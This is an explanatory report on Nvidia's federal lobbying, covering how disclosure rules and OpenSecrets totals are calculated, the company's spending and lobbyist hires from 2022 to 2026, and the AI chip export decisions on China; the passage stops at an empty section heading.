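# Nvidia's lobbying in Washington and its growth in OpenSecrets data

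## How federal lobbying is counted, and what Nvidia reported before 2023

Nvidia, based in Santa Clara, California, designs graphics processing units (GPUs). It first sold these chips for video games, and AI developers now use them to train and run their models. Lobbying is the attempt to influence lawmakers and officials through direct contact, usually by paid lobbyists. It is legal in the United States, but the Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) requires lobbying firms, and organisations that employ lobbyists, to register and to report their federal lobbying every quarter. OpenSecrets, a nonpartisan research group, adds up those reports into yearly totals for each company and industry, which news stories about corporate lobbying often quote.

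Nvidia's lobbying totals were very small until recently. The company spent $90,000 in 2022, according to OpenSecrets data cited in *Nvidia lashes out at Biden's last-minute export controls on AI chips* (Goldman, 2025). The total was about $640,000 in 2024 and close to $5 million in 2025. Nvidia's lobbying did grow, but the early and late figures don't measure quite the same thing because of how its spending is reported and counted.

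### Who has to register

Nvidia can pay a lobbying firm, which then files a report with Nvidia as the client. Or it can employ lobbyists itself and file its own report. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) covers both cases. A firm must register for a client if it expects more than $3,500 in lobbying income from that client in a quarter. A company with in-house lobbyists must register if it expects its lobbying expenses to exceed $16,000 in a quarter. (These thresholds date from January 2025 and move with inflation every four years.)

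Neither duty applies unless at least one person counts as a lobbyist. A lobbyist must be paid, make more than one lobbying contact, and spend at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying activities over any three-month period. A contact is a call, letter, email or conversation with a covered official about policy. Lobbying activities also include the research and planning behind the contacts.

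Under this test, a firm can lobby for a client without having to register. If one lawyer devotes 15% of her work for the client to lobbying and talks to officials, while a colleague devotes 25% but talks to none, neither counts as a lobbyist. The firm then need not register for that client, however much the client pays.

"Covered officials" in Congress are members and their staff. In the executive branch, they are the president and vice-president, the staff of the Executive Office of the President, senior appointees, generals and admirals, and a class of lower-ranking political appointees. Most career civil servants are not covered. This is a large gap for a chip exporter, because career staff at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls, do much of the daily work on export licences. A company can talk to them at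 length without making a lobbying contact. Communications that a licence requires don't count as lobbying contacts either, but an attempt to change a covered official's mind about policy does.

A company can have a vice-president for government affairs but no registered lobbyist, as Nvidia seems to have done. Ned Finkle held that title in January 2025, when he attacked new chip rules in a blog post that Goldman quoted. Nvidia's current registration as an employer of lobbyists took effect only on 31 March 2025.

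### What a quarterly report contains

Reports are due 20 days after the quarter ends. The filer reports an amount of money, the general issue areas, the specific issues (with any bill numbers), the chambers and agencies contacted, and the names of the lobbyists. New lobbyists must also list the covered government posts they held in the previous 20 years. The filer does not have to name any official, give the date of any meeting, or state which side of an issue the lobbyist took.

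For the first quarter of 2026, NVIDIA (2026) reported lobbying expenses of $1,290,000. It listed five issue areas: trade, energy, labour and antitrust, the computer industry, and defence. It named the same five in-house lobbyists under each, but cited bills only under trade. The bodies it contacted included both chambers of Congress, the National Security Council and the Commerce Department. It did not list BIS separately.

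The amount is a good-faith estimate, rounded to the nearest $10,000. If it is under $5,000, filers tick a box and give no figure. A firm that earned $5,700 from a client therefore reports $10,000, while one that earned $4,900 reports no figure. Rounding barely affects a quarterly total of $1,290,000, but it can throw off a small client's yearly total from a single firm by as much as $20,000.

A lobbying firm reports its *income* from the client, while a company with in-house lobbyists reports its *expenses*. These include salaries, office overhead, travel and all payments to outside lobbying firms. The company must also ask each of its trade associations what share of its dues goes to lobbying, and add that share. The total includes the cost of lobbying by staff who are not lobbyists. In one example from the U.S. House of Representatives guidance, a defence contractor's chief executive flies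 to Washington to discuss a contract with a covered official. He spends too little time lobbying to count as a lobbyist, but the company must report his plane ticket and the portion of his pay for that time. Nvidia would likewise have to include part of the cost of any lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang, though it need not name him.

Checks on these estimates are light. The congressional offices that receive the reports can query them but can't enforce the law, which is the job of the US Attorney for the District of Columbia. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, reviews samples of the reports. For its *2025 Lobbying Disclosure*, it asked filers whether they had written documents supporting items such as the amounts.

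### Methods A, B and C

A company that reports expenses must also state which method it used to define them. Method A uses the LDA's definitions. Methods B and C let an organisation reuse the lobbying figure it already calculates for tax purposes. Nvidia's report for the first quarter of 2026 uses method C. A filer that chooses a tax method must use it for the whole calendar year, so Nvidia's other 2026 reports should also use method C.

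| Method | Who may use it | State and grassroots lobbying | Executive-branch contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (LDA definitions) | Any organisation with in-house lobbyists | Left out | Counts contacts with all covered officials |
| B (tax code, section 6033(b)(8)) | Charities that report lobbying to the tax authority | Included | Counts attempts to influence legislation |
| C (tax code, section 162(e)) | Businesses and trade associations | Included | Counts fewer officials than A |

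Grassroots lobbying means urging the public to press lawmakers, for example through advertisements. A company using method A leaves out the price of advertising space, while one using method C must include grassroots costs and the cost of lobbying state officials, and may not subtract them to get a purely federal figure. A method C total can therefore include money that wasn't spent on federal lobbying, and the report doesn't list that amount separately.

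Section 162(e) covers fewer executive branch contacts than the LDA. When a company wants to influence an agency's own decisions rather than legislation, section 162(e) counts only approaches to the president and vice-president, White House staff, the top two officers of other units in the Executive Office, and cabinet-level officials and their immediate deputies. The head of BIS is an under secretary of commerce, a post that the LDA covers but section 162(e), on an ordinary reading, does not. Under method C, Nvidia could therefore leave out the cost of lobbying the head of BIS about an export rule, while including money it spent on lobbying in a state capital. The filing does not show whether the net effect raises or lowers Nvidia's figure.

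### From the filings to an OpenSecrets total

OpenSecrets, formerly the Center for Responsive Politics, takes the reports from the Senate's public records office, cleans them and standardises the names of people and organisations, as Sunlight Foundation's *Lobbying Methodology* describes. It must then add two overlapping kinds of figures.

If a company spends $100,000 in a quarter on its own lobbying staff and $40,000 on an outside firm, it reports $140,000 in expenses, and the firm reports $40,000 in income. The correct total is $140,000. Adding the two reports would count the firm's fee twice and give $180,000.

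In *Income vs Expenses* (Bach, 2025), a thread on the OpenSecrets data forum, Dan Auble, a senior researcher at the group, explained how to avoid counting the same money twice. OpenSecrets merges income and expenses into one "amount" field, and a second field shows whether a lobbying firm filed the report. Another marker lets users drop the reports that would cause double counting. If a client files its own reports, its yearly total is the sum of its four quarterly expense figures, since these should already include the outside fees. If it files none, the total is the sum of what its outside firms reported.

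Auble said more bluntly that nobody can accurately calculate spending by issue. Most reports list several issues but give only one total, without showing how the money was divided. Nvidia's report for the first quarter of 2026 gives a total of $1,290,000 in this way. Some of that, possibly most, went to lobbying on export controls, but any dollar figure for that share is a guess.

Other compilers can get different totals from the same filings. Legis1, a company that tracks lobbying data, gives three reasons: filers amend their reports, publishers differ on how they group subsidiaries, and a client with both in-house staff and outside firms can be counted in more than one way.

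The merged field also hides a change in what Nvidia's totals cover. Unless Nvidia had an earlier registration that lapsed, every amount up to early 2025 is income that outside firms reported, which leaves out Nvidia's own staff, its executives' time and the lobbying share of its trade-association dues. Later totals include all three. Part of the jump from 2024 to 2025 therefore comes from the wider coverage, but it is impossible to calculate how much from the filings because Nvidia never had to report the earlier in-house costs.

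The dues matter most for the early years. Goldman wrote that Nvidia had frequently left its advocacy to trade associations, so the years when it reported the least spending were also the years when it relied on advocacy that the figures did not include. Even now, the dues are reported only as part of a single total. In a resolution listed in the database of ICCR, an investor coalition, shareholders ask Nvidia to publish the amount and recipient of each payment for indirect lobbying.

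### Nvidia's totals up to 2022

The $90,000 for 2022 fits the filing record. Tiber Creek Group, a Washington lobbying firm, registered to lobby for Nvidia with an effective date of 26 October 2022. That is normally the day the client hires the firm, so Tiber Creek had about nine and a half weeks of that year to bill for. Billing $90,000 in that time is equivalent to roughly $490,000 a year, close to the OpenSecrets total of $500,000 for 2023. This suggests that Nvidia paid for little or no registered lobbying in the first nine months of 2022 and then spent at a steady rate. It isn't proof, since other firms may have worked for Nvidia in either year.

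Nvidia's lobbying before 2022 is harder to document. Legis1 counts 44 Nvidia disclosures "since 2015", worth $5.31 million in all, but it does not date the early ones or give their amounts, and the 2015 start date is unconfirmed. Subtracting the $3.46 million in Nvidia's in-house reports for 2025 and the totals for 2022, 2023 and 2024 leaves at most about $620,000 for 2015 to 2021, or less than $90,000 a year. The true figure could easily be zero, because Legis1 may have counted outside firms' 2025 fees twice, once separately and once as part of Nvidia's in-house expenses. Either way, Nvidia was close to absent from the federal lobbying record before the autumn of 2022.

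### Why Nvidia needed little from Washington, and what changed

Nvidia designs chips and pays other companies, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, to make them. It had no American chip factories to subsidise, and its main customers were gamers, computer makers and, later, data centres. Other chip companies had more at stake. Intel runs its own factories and, as Legis1 notes, lobbied extensively over how the government would carry out the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises chip production in the United States. Qualcomm, which like Nvidia leaves manufacturing to others, depends on wireless patents and standards, and spent years fighting a federal antitrust case over its patent licences. Goldman reported that Nvidia spent little on direct lobbying compared with many of its peers. Nvidia did deal with Congress in other ways. For example, it testified to a Senate committee on the safety of self-driving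 cars, but such testimony is not a lobbying contact under the LDA. In early 2025 the Deccan Herald still called the company "a rookie in Washington", where it had opened its first office only the year before.

Export controls are rules that forbid certain sales abroad or require a government licence for them. Around the start of September 2022, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell its best AI chips, the A100 and H100, to China. On 7 October, BIS issued a general rule requiring a licence for any chip that exceeded two thresholds, one for computing power and one for the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for the Chinese market whose slower links kept them under the second threshold. In October 2023, BIS dropped the link-speed threshold and relied on computing power and computing power relative to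 chip area. The new rule also covered the A800 and H800, so Nvidia had to design a weaker chip again.

This gave Nvidia a direct stake in where a single agency, BIS, set a technical threshold. A small change could open or close the Chinese market for a whole product, and BIS had shown that it would change the threshold within a year.

The dates support the view that the export controls led Nvidia to lobby. Tiber Creek's registration took effect 19 days after the October 2022 rule, and a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. ProPublica's *Lobbying by NVIDIA Corporation* describes an outside engagement, very probably the same one, whose lobbyists registered to work on international trade and national security and later contacted the House and the Commerce Department. The general surge in AI lobbying came after Nvidia hired Tiber Creek. *Generative Influence*, a study by Tanglis and O'Grady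 (2026) for the advocacy group Public Citizen, counted lobbyists whose reports mentioned AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles. It found 1,311 in 2020, 1,332 in 2022 and 2,210 in 2023. From 2023 on, the export controls and the AI boom both pushed Nvidia to lobby more, and the yearly totals can't show how much each contributed.

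## Nvidia's spending and hiring from 2023 to 2026

Nvidia's reported lobbying spending stayed small while it relied on outside firms. It multiplied in 2025, when the company began filing its own reports, and continued at about the same yearly rate in the first half of 2026.

| Period | Reported spending | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $500,000 | Fees of outside firms |
| 2024 | $640,000 | Fees of outside firms |
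| 2025 | $4.97 million | Nvidia's own expenses, including outside fees |
| January–June 2025 | $1.56 million | Same |
| July–September 2025 | $1.90 million | Same |
| October–December 2025 | $1.46 million | Same (first reported as $1.44 million) |
| January–March 2026 | $1.29 million | Same |
| April–June 2026 | $1.25 million | Same |

The periods listed for 2025 add up to $4.92 million, which is $50,000 less than the yearly total. Amended reports probably explain the difference.

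### How the totals add up

By 2024 two outside firms, Tiber Creek Group and the Nickles Group, had registered to lobby for Nvidia. Congress.wiki, a site that compiles lobbying filings, shows Nickles reporting $320,000 over four filings, an average of $80,000 each. If both firms received $80,000 a quarter in 2024, their combined total was $640,000 for the year. That rate is an inference, because the Nickles filings mention chip-security laws and some of them probably date from 2025 or later. A second figure supports the estimate. In *As Washington Debates Major Tech and AI Policy Changes, Big Tech's Lobbying is Relentless*, an analysis for the advocacy group Issue One, Minkin (2025) found that Nvidia spent 388% more in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier. A rise from $320,000 to $1.56 million is 388%, and two firms at $80,000 a quarter would earn $320,000 in six months.

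The same rate, $80,000 a quarter for each firm, also fits the 2023 total of $500,000. Tiber Creek would have earned $320,000 over the year. Nickles, whose registration took effect on 1 June, would have earned $160,000 in the second half, which leaves $20,000 for June. This explains the total better than Tiber Creek alone continuing to bill at its late-2022 rate.

Published totals for 2025 range from $4.9 million to $4.97 million. Legis1 lists $1.9 million for Nvidia's third quarter and a "total 2025" in-house budget of $3.46 million, but the larger figure covers only the first three quarters. Quiver Quantitative, a data company that posts new filings, showed two reports for the fourth quarter, first one of $1.44 million and then one of $1.46 million. Adding the first to Legis1's three-quarter figure gives $4.90 million for the year, which matches Bloomberg's count of $4.9 million, cited in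 *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026). Adding the second gives $4.92 million.

Two other counts are higher. Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories During First Year* gives $4.95 million, and the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, gives $4.97 million. The $20,000 difference between them equals the fourth-quarter revision. Each count is also $50,000 above the corresponding sum of quarterly figures. The simplest explanation is that Nvidia raised its figures for earlier quarters by $50,000 and that Issue One counted before the fourth-quarter revision. Congress.wiki does list amended reports for the first and third quarters, but without amounts. The highest total is less than 2% above the lowest.

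Nvidia's spending peaked in the third quarter of 2025. The $2.54 million it reported for the first half of 2026 was 63% more than a year earlier, but 24% less than in the second half of 2025.

### The lobbyists

Nvidia's own registration took effect on 31 March 2025, and three more outside firms followed that year. The Vogel Group's *Lobbying Registration* (2025) took effect on 5 August. It lists six lobbyists, including a former chief counsel to a Republican Senate majority leader and a former deputy chief of staff at the Office of the US Trade Representative. BGR Government Affairs (2026) dates its engagement to 14 August. Two of its five lobbyists on the account had worked for Senator Roger Wicker, who chairs the committee that drafts the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. A third, Dan Greenwood, had handled relations with Congress for the White House and the National Security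 Council.

Nvidia had also hired Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck by the autumn. Legis1 counts ten lobbyists in the firm's registration, including former congressional leadership staff from both parties. Among the ten are Nadeam Elshami, a former chief of staff to the House Democratic leader, and apparently Ed Royce, a former Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which handles export-control bills.

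*Nvidia (NASDAQ: NVDA) Builds Lobbying Army* (Scott, 2026) describes a company "scrambling to catch up" before congressional hearings in December 2026, and cites its use of BGR and Brownstein. But Nvidia had hired both firms more than a year earlier, during the fights over chip exports. Scott also names Joshua A. Levy, a lawyer who specialises in congressional investigations, whose hiring is more consistent with preparing for the hearings.

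The new firms don't account for most of the growth in spending. The Vogel Group reported only $40,000 for the third quarter of 2025, and BGR reported $120,000 for the fourth. If Tiber Creek and Nickles still charged $80,000 each in the fourth quarter, Vogel charged $60,000, and Brownstein charged as much as BGR, outside fees would total $460,000, less than a third of the $1.46 million Nvidia reported. The other $1 million would be in-house costs and association dues.

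Nvidia's report for the first quarter of 2026 gives the former government posts of four of its five in-house lobbyists, and Legis1 adds their earlier lobbying work:

- Stewart Barber advised Republican Senator Saxby Chambliss, then worked at the Office of the US Trade Representative and in the White House during Donald Trump's first term. He later lobbied for Intel on export controls.
- Zachary Isakowitz worked at the Treasury in the same administration. He was then legislative director for Representative Michael McCaul, a Republican who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee for part of that time. He came to Nvidia from the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the chip companies' trade group.
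- Flynn Rico-Johnson worked for two Democrats, Senator Amy Klobuchar and Representative Doris Matsui, and then for a member of the Federal Communications Commission until June 2025.
- David Shahoulian spent about eleven years with Democratic Representative Zoe Lofgren and the House Judiciary Committee, and held senior posts at the Department of Homeland Security under Presidents Obama and Biden. He later lobbied for Intel on the CHIPS Act.

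The fifth, Ned Finkle, lists no government post. The other four are evenly split between the parties, and three of them had already lobbied for the chip industry.

The filing also shows that Rico-Johnson left Klobuchar's office in October 2018, so the hire is weak evidence that Nvidia expected more antitrust scrutiny. Legis1 had drawn that conclusion from the hire, writing that Rico-Johnson had recently come from the office of Klobuchar, a leading voice on technology and competition.

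Turner (2026) wrote in *Brian Mast: $10.5 million lobbying push for China chip sales* that Nvidia had expanded its "lobbying staff" from 4 in 2022 to 34. Most of these people must work for outside firms. Nvidia's own five, plus six at Vogel, five at BGR and ten at Brownstein, make 26, which leaves eight for Tiber Creek and Nickles.

In June 2026 Nvidia also hired Bruce Andrews, who had been deputy secretary of commerce under Obama and later ran government affairs at Intel. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is part of the Commerce Department. Andrews's name will appear in Nvidia's quarterly lobbying reports only if he meets the legal definition of a lobbyist.

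### The political action committee

Nvidia had formed a federal political action committee (PAC) by late August 2026, according to Lee's *Nvidia forms PAC to expand Washington lobbying* (2026). US companies may not give their own money to federal candidates, but a company PAC can collect voluntary donations, mostly from managers and shareholders, and give a candidate up to $5,000 per election. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia gears up its influence in Washington, forming PAC* reported that the company told employees that Congress's decisions over the coming years could substantially affect the AI industry.

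The PAC reports its donations to the Federal Election Commission as campaign money, so they do not add to the lobbying totals above. Nvidia formed the committee about ten weeks before the November midterm elections, which left little time to raise money for them. Nvidia's policy on political activity also allows the company itself to support political organisations and causes where the law permits, and commits it to reporting such contributions twice a year.

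### Who counted the money

Goldman took the $90,000 figure for 2022 from OpenSecrets, but much of the recent reporting on Nvidia uses other counts. For 2025 and 2026, Bloomberg, Issue One and the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, worked directly from the filings. Tanglis and O'Grady did use OpenSecrets, but for the number of federal lobbyists in 2025 (13,699), and found that more than 3,500 of them had lobbied on AI.

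Issue One's and OpenSecrets' methods give similar totals for Nvidia's early years. Issue One counted $6.19 million from December 2022 to the end of 2025. Subtracting its figures for 2024 and 2025 leaves $600,000 for the period before 2024. OpenSecrets' totals for 2022 and 2023 add up to $590,000.

Lobbying totals for some other companies vary more depending on who compiled them. Bloomberg and Issue One both put Meta's 2025 spending at $26.29 million, but for Alphabet, Google's parent company, Bloomberg reported $13.10 million and Issue One reported $16.62 million. The gap could come from counting subsidiaries or outside firms differently.

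The sources also interpreted the spending differently. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Fuels Tech's $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026) described it as part of a strategy that also included White House visits and flattery of the president. Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, wrote that the spending "paid off" and that Nvidia had landed several major policy wins. Its evidence is that favourable decisions followed the spending, which doesn't show that the spending caused them. POGO more cautiously linked the rise in AI companies' lobbying to public criticism and the prospect of regulation, and noted that some of the companies favour more oversight.

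Two of the 2026 reports seem to disagree about how much Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic spent on lobbying in the second quarter. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026), citing CNBC, reported that Nvidia spent $1.25 million, Anthropic $1.97 million and OpenAI $1.2 million. The headline is therefore true of the two AI companies combined, but not of OpenAI alone. In October, POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reported that the same three companies had spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 22% more than in the second. That implies about $6.15 million for the second quarter, but The Next Web's figures add up to only $4.42 million. If Nvidia spent the entire $1.73 million difference, its second-quarter total would be almost $3 million, well above Anthropic's.

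The Next Web's second-quarter figures for Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are almost certainly correct. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) gives the same three figures from its own review of the filings. POGO's totals also look high. POGO wrote that the companies' combined $7.5 million was nearly 60% more than a year earlier, which implies about $4.7 million for the third quarter of 2025. Nvidia reported $1.9 million for that quarter, and OpenAI spent about $900,000 if it spread its spending evenly over the second half of the year. That would leave $1.9 million for Anthropic. Anthropic had spent less than $1 million in the second quarter of 2025, and its $1.97 million a year later was a record.

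So the difference probably comes from POGO's method, which may have added outside firms' income to company totals that already include those fees. For this to explain the difference, outside firms would need to have earned $1.73 million from the three companies in one quarter, equal to 39% of what the companies reported, which is high but possible. POGO's 22% increase may still be about right, since the same method would inflate both quarters, but its $7.5 million figure can't be used to calculate Nvidia's share.

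### Is Nvidia a major lobbying spender?

| Company | 2025 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.29 million | $5.99 million |
| Amazon | $17.89 million | $4.36 million |
| Nvidia | $4.97 million | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $2.99 million | $1.20 million |
| Anthropic | Not in Issue One's 2025 list | $1.97 million |

Nvidia is a mid-sized spender on lobbying. In 2025 it spent less than a fifth as much as Meta and a little over a quarter as much as Amazon. Bloomberg counted $4.9 million for Nvidia, under 5% of the $109 million in the headline. Lockheed Martin, a defence contractor, spent $4.18 million in the second quarter of 2026 alone, according to The Next Web. Nvidia's spending is also tiny for the first company to be worth more than $5 trillion.

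Nvidia spent about $4.3 million more on lobbying in 2025 than in 2024. According to Issue One's figures, Meta's spending rose by about $1.9 million and Alphabet's by about $1.8 million, so Nvidia's increase was larger than theirs combined. The word "major" in Bloomberg's headline is fair if judged by growth, although an unknown part of Nvidia's increase reflects costs it did not have to report before 2025.

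### Trade associations and the $10.5 million figure

The Revolving Door Project lists three of Nvidia's trade associations that lobbied the federal government in 2025: SIA ($1.82 million), the Information Technology Industry Council ($2.88 million) and TechNet ($1.97 million). These amounts are the associations' entire federal lobbying budgets, which many companies help fund, and Nvidia's share is not public.

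On 1 December 2026, CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) reported a much larger sum, nearly $10.5 million, for a lobbying effort to preserve the industry's ability to sell technology to China. According to the article, Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel and a longtime SIA board member, had helped run the effort. Turner's retelling gives two components for 2025, about $1.8 million from SIA and nearly $5 million from Nvidia.

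Those two amounts total $6.79 million. In *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*, Pritchard (2026) compared the CBS figure with the filings and could not account for the remaining $3.7 million.

A longer period might explain the difference. Nvidia reported $2.54 million for the first half of 2026, and SIA reported $450,000 for the first quarter. If SIA spent the same amount in the second quarter, the total from January 2025 to June 2026 would be $10.23 million, which is close to the CBS figure. Nvidia's spending through September 2026 plus SIA's for 2025 alone would also come close if Nvidia spent about as much in the third quarter as in the second, but that would mix two different periods. Adding the other two associations to the 2025 figures gives $11.64 million, which is too high. Because more than one combination comes close to $10.5 million, a near match is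 weak evidence of how CBS reached its number.

Even a correct sum would overstate spending on lobbying over chip sales to China, because it would include other issues and neither Nvidia nor the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) divides its spending by issue. SIA (2025) reported $500,000 for the first quarter of 2025 across nine issue areas. Export controls appear under two of them, trade and defence. The rest of the report covers matters such as visas for skilled workers, research funding, tax credits and rules on industrial chemicals. A year later, SIA (2026) again listed nine areas but included more chip-export bills.

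The sum also counts some money twice, because the lobbying share of Nvidia's SIA dues should appear in both organisations' reports. The $6.79 million for 2025 is therefore an upper limit on what Nvidia and SIA together reported spending on lobbying on all federal issues. The part spent on lobbying about chip sales to China is smaller, but the amount is unknown.

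## The AI diffusion rule and chip sales to China

In January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI diffusion rule. Earlier chip controls had aimed at China and a limited group of other countries, but this rule applied worldwide. Nvidia publicly attacked it and lobbied on it, and the Trump administration dropped it four months later. A series of decisions about chip sales to China followed, several of which favored Nvidia.

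### What the rule did

The rule sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy advanced AI chips almost without limit. China, Russia and about twenty other countries under US arms embargoes could expect BIS to refuse a licence. All other countries, including India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland and the Gulf states, fell into the middle tier.

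BIS set the middle tier's caps in total processing performance (TPP), a score that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Each country could import 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027, or roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A government could double its cap by signing a security agreement with Washington. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year per buyer needed no licence and did not count towards the cap. Large cloud companies could apply for a status that exempted them from the country caps. An American company with that status had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country.

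BIS argued that advanced AI could help an adversary design weapons and carry out cyberattacks. It also said Chinese companies were getting round the existing controls by buying chips through third countries and renting them in foreign data centres. A worldwide licensing system would make both workarounds harder. BIS also wanted the largest AI training sites to stay in the United States and allied countries, and it offered more chips to governments and companies that adopted American security standards.

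Ned Finkle, Nvidia's head of government affairs, criticized the rule in a blog post the day it was announced. He wrote that officials had drafted the rule's more than 200 pages in secret, that it covered technology already found in ordinary gaming computers, and that it would push foreign buyers towards other suppliers. He also praised the first Trump administration's approach to AI, a week before Trump's second term began.

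Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the think tank RAND, defended the rule. He argued that most commercial buyers would never reach the caps, and that the United States could trade access to chips for better security while it still led the market. Anthropic also backed the rule, and asked BIS to lower the limit below which orders needed no licence. The company had a commercial interest in the rule, which would hold back its Chinese competitors.

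The two sides disagreed mainly about how soon Chinese companies could replace Nvidia abroad. If Huawei could export good AI chips in volume, the caps would send it customers and gain little security; otherwise, middle-tier buyers had no other supplier to turn to. The short-term evidence favoured the rule's defenders. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Trump appointee who heads BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and would sell most of them in China. But the caps ran to 2027, which gave buyers time and a reason to look for other suppliers, as Nvidia had warned.

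### The rule in Nvidia's filing, and its end

Nvidia reported $940,000 in lobbying expenses for the first quarter of 2025. The issues it listed included "Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Interim Final Rule (IFR) 00636", according to Quiver Quantitative. The diffusion rule is document 2025-00636 in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. A search of the filings for the word "diffusion" could therefore miss the entry.

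Nvidia's lobbying covered more general subjects in early 2024 than in early 2025, by which time it had moved towards particular export rules. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months* reports that Nvidia paid $80,000 each to two firms in the first quarter of 2024, which lobbied on the CHIPS Act, AI policy, the semiconductor trade and wireless technology. These payments confirm the rate inferred above from the yearly total.

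On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The rule legally remained in place, although news reports usually call the announcement a rescission. Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) dates the formal removal of most of the rule to 19 November 2026. Until then, companies could not be sure which parts still applied.

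### The decisions on China

Nvidia had designed the H20 for China after BIS tightened its thresholds in October 2023. Citing two anonymous sources, Connecticut Public (2025) reported on 9 April 2025 that the White House had put planned H20 restrictions on hold after Huang attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. The same day, the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, according to the company's later disclosure to investors. Nvidia said that this would cost it $5.5 billion in unsold stock and purchase commitments.

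Nvidia announced on 14 July that the government had promised to grant the licences after all. In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from licensed sales to China. Trump told reporters that he had asked for 20% and that Huang had bargained him down. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, called the deal a "dangerous misuse" of export controls, as Legis1 noted. Lawyers questioned the deal because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export-control statute forbids licence fees.

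The deal brought in little money. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. BIS turned this into a rule in January 2026. The agency would consider licence applications case by case, require independent testing of the chips in the United States, and cap each product's sales to China at half the volume sold to American customers. In February 2026 Nvidia told investors that it had earned nothing yet from the H200 in China and did not know whether Beijing would let the chips in.

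The most recent change, a rule of 19 November 2026, went against Nvidia. It requires a licence, anywhere in the world, for advanced chips that the seller knows will go to a data centre serving Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is a qualifying US-headquartered company. All five countries had been in the diffusion rule's middle tier, so the administration has restored part of the reach of a rule it had dropped, but without the caps. Sales to China itself still require a licence.

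### Did the money come first?

| Decision | Effect on Nvidia | Spending in the quarter before | Spending in the same quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 licence requirement, April 2025 | Unfavourable | $940,000 | $620,000 |
| End of the diffusion rule, May 2025 | Favourable | $940,000 | $620,000 |
| H20 reversal, July 2025 | Favourable | $620,000 | $1.90 million |
| Revenue-sharing deal, August 2025 | Favourable, at a price | $620,000 | $1.90 million |
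| H200 approval, December 2025 | Favourable, at a price | $1.90 million | $1.46 million |

Nvidia spent money on lobbying before every decision, but the amounts don't match the results. The $940,000 it spent in one quarter preceded both a costly defeat in April and a victory five weeks later. The H20 reversal followed Nvidia's lowest-spending quarter of the year. Nvidia hired the Vogel Group and BGR in August, after the reversal, so those firms can't have contributed to it. The timing fits best for the H200 decision, which followed Nvidia's highest-spending quarter. But Nvidia was also lobbying Congress on chip bills that autumn, and its reports don't show how much it spent on each. The November 2026 rule followed at least four quarters in which Nvidia spent more than $1.2 million each.

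The change of president explains the end of the diffusion rule fairly well. Biden's officials issued the rule in their last week, and it ended before any company had to comply. The change of president can't explain the H20 decisions, because the same administration imposed the licence requirement and reversed it within about three months.

Foreign buyers also helped end the diffusion rule. Morrison Foerster's note describes protests from industry and from US partners and allies, and BIS cited diplomatic damage as a reason. On the day of BIS's announcement, Trump was in Saudi Arabia, a middle-tier country under the rule, where Nvidia agreed to sell 18,000 of its newest chips to a state-backed company. This pressure has no obvious bearing on the H20 and H200 decisions, which were about sales to China.

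The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the H20 reversal was part of a trade deal in which China would resume exports of rare-earth magnets. An official may prefer to credit a trade deal rather than a company's lobbying, but China had restricted those exports in April, and American manufacturers needed the magnets. Trade talks don't always loosen the rules, though. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) pointed out that the November 2026 restrictions came just as Trump was preparing to meet Xi Jinping.

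Huang's meetings with Trump match the decisions more closely than the spending does. He saw the president on 10 July 2025, four days before Nvidia announced the H20 reversal, and on 6 August, two days before BIS began issuing the licences. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators* (Brown, 2025) reports that they met again on 3 December, five days before the H200 announcement. The Mar-a-Lago dinner in April is the exception, since a restriction followed it. The dates alone prove little, because a chief executive is likely to ask for a meeting when he knows a decision is near. Trump's own account of the August bargaining is better evidence, because it describes Huang negotiating the terms in person.

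### The inquiries of 2026

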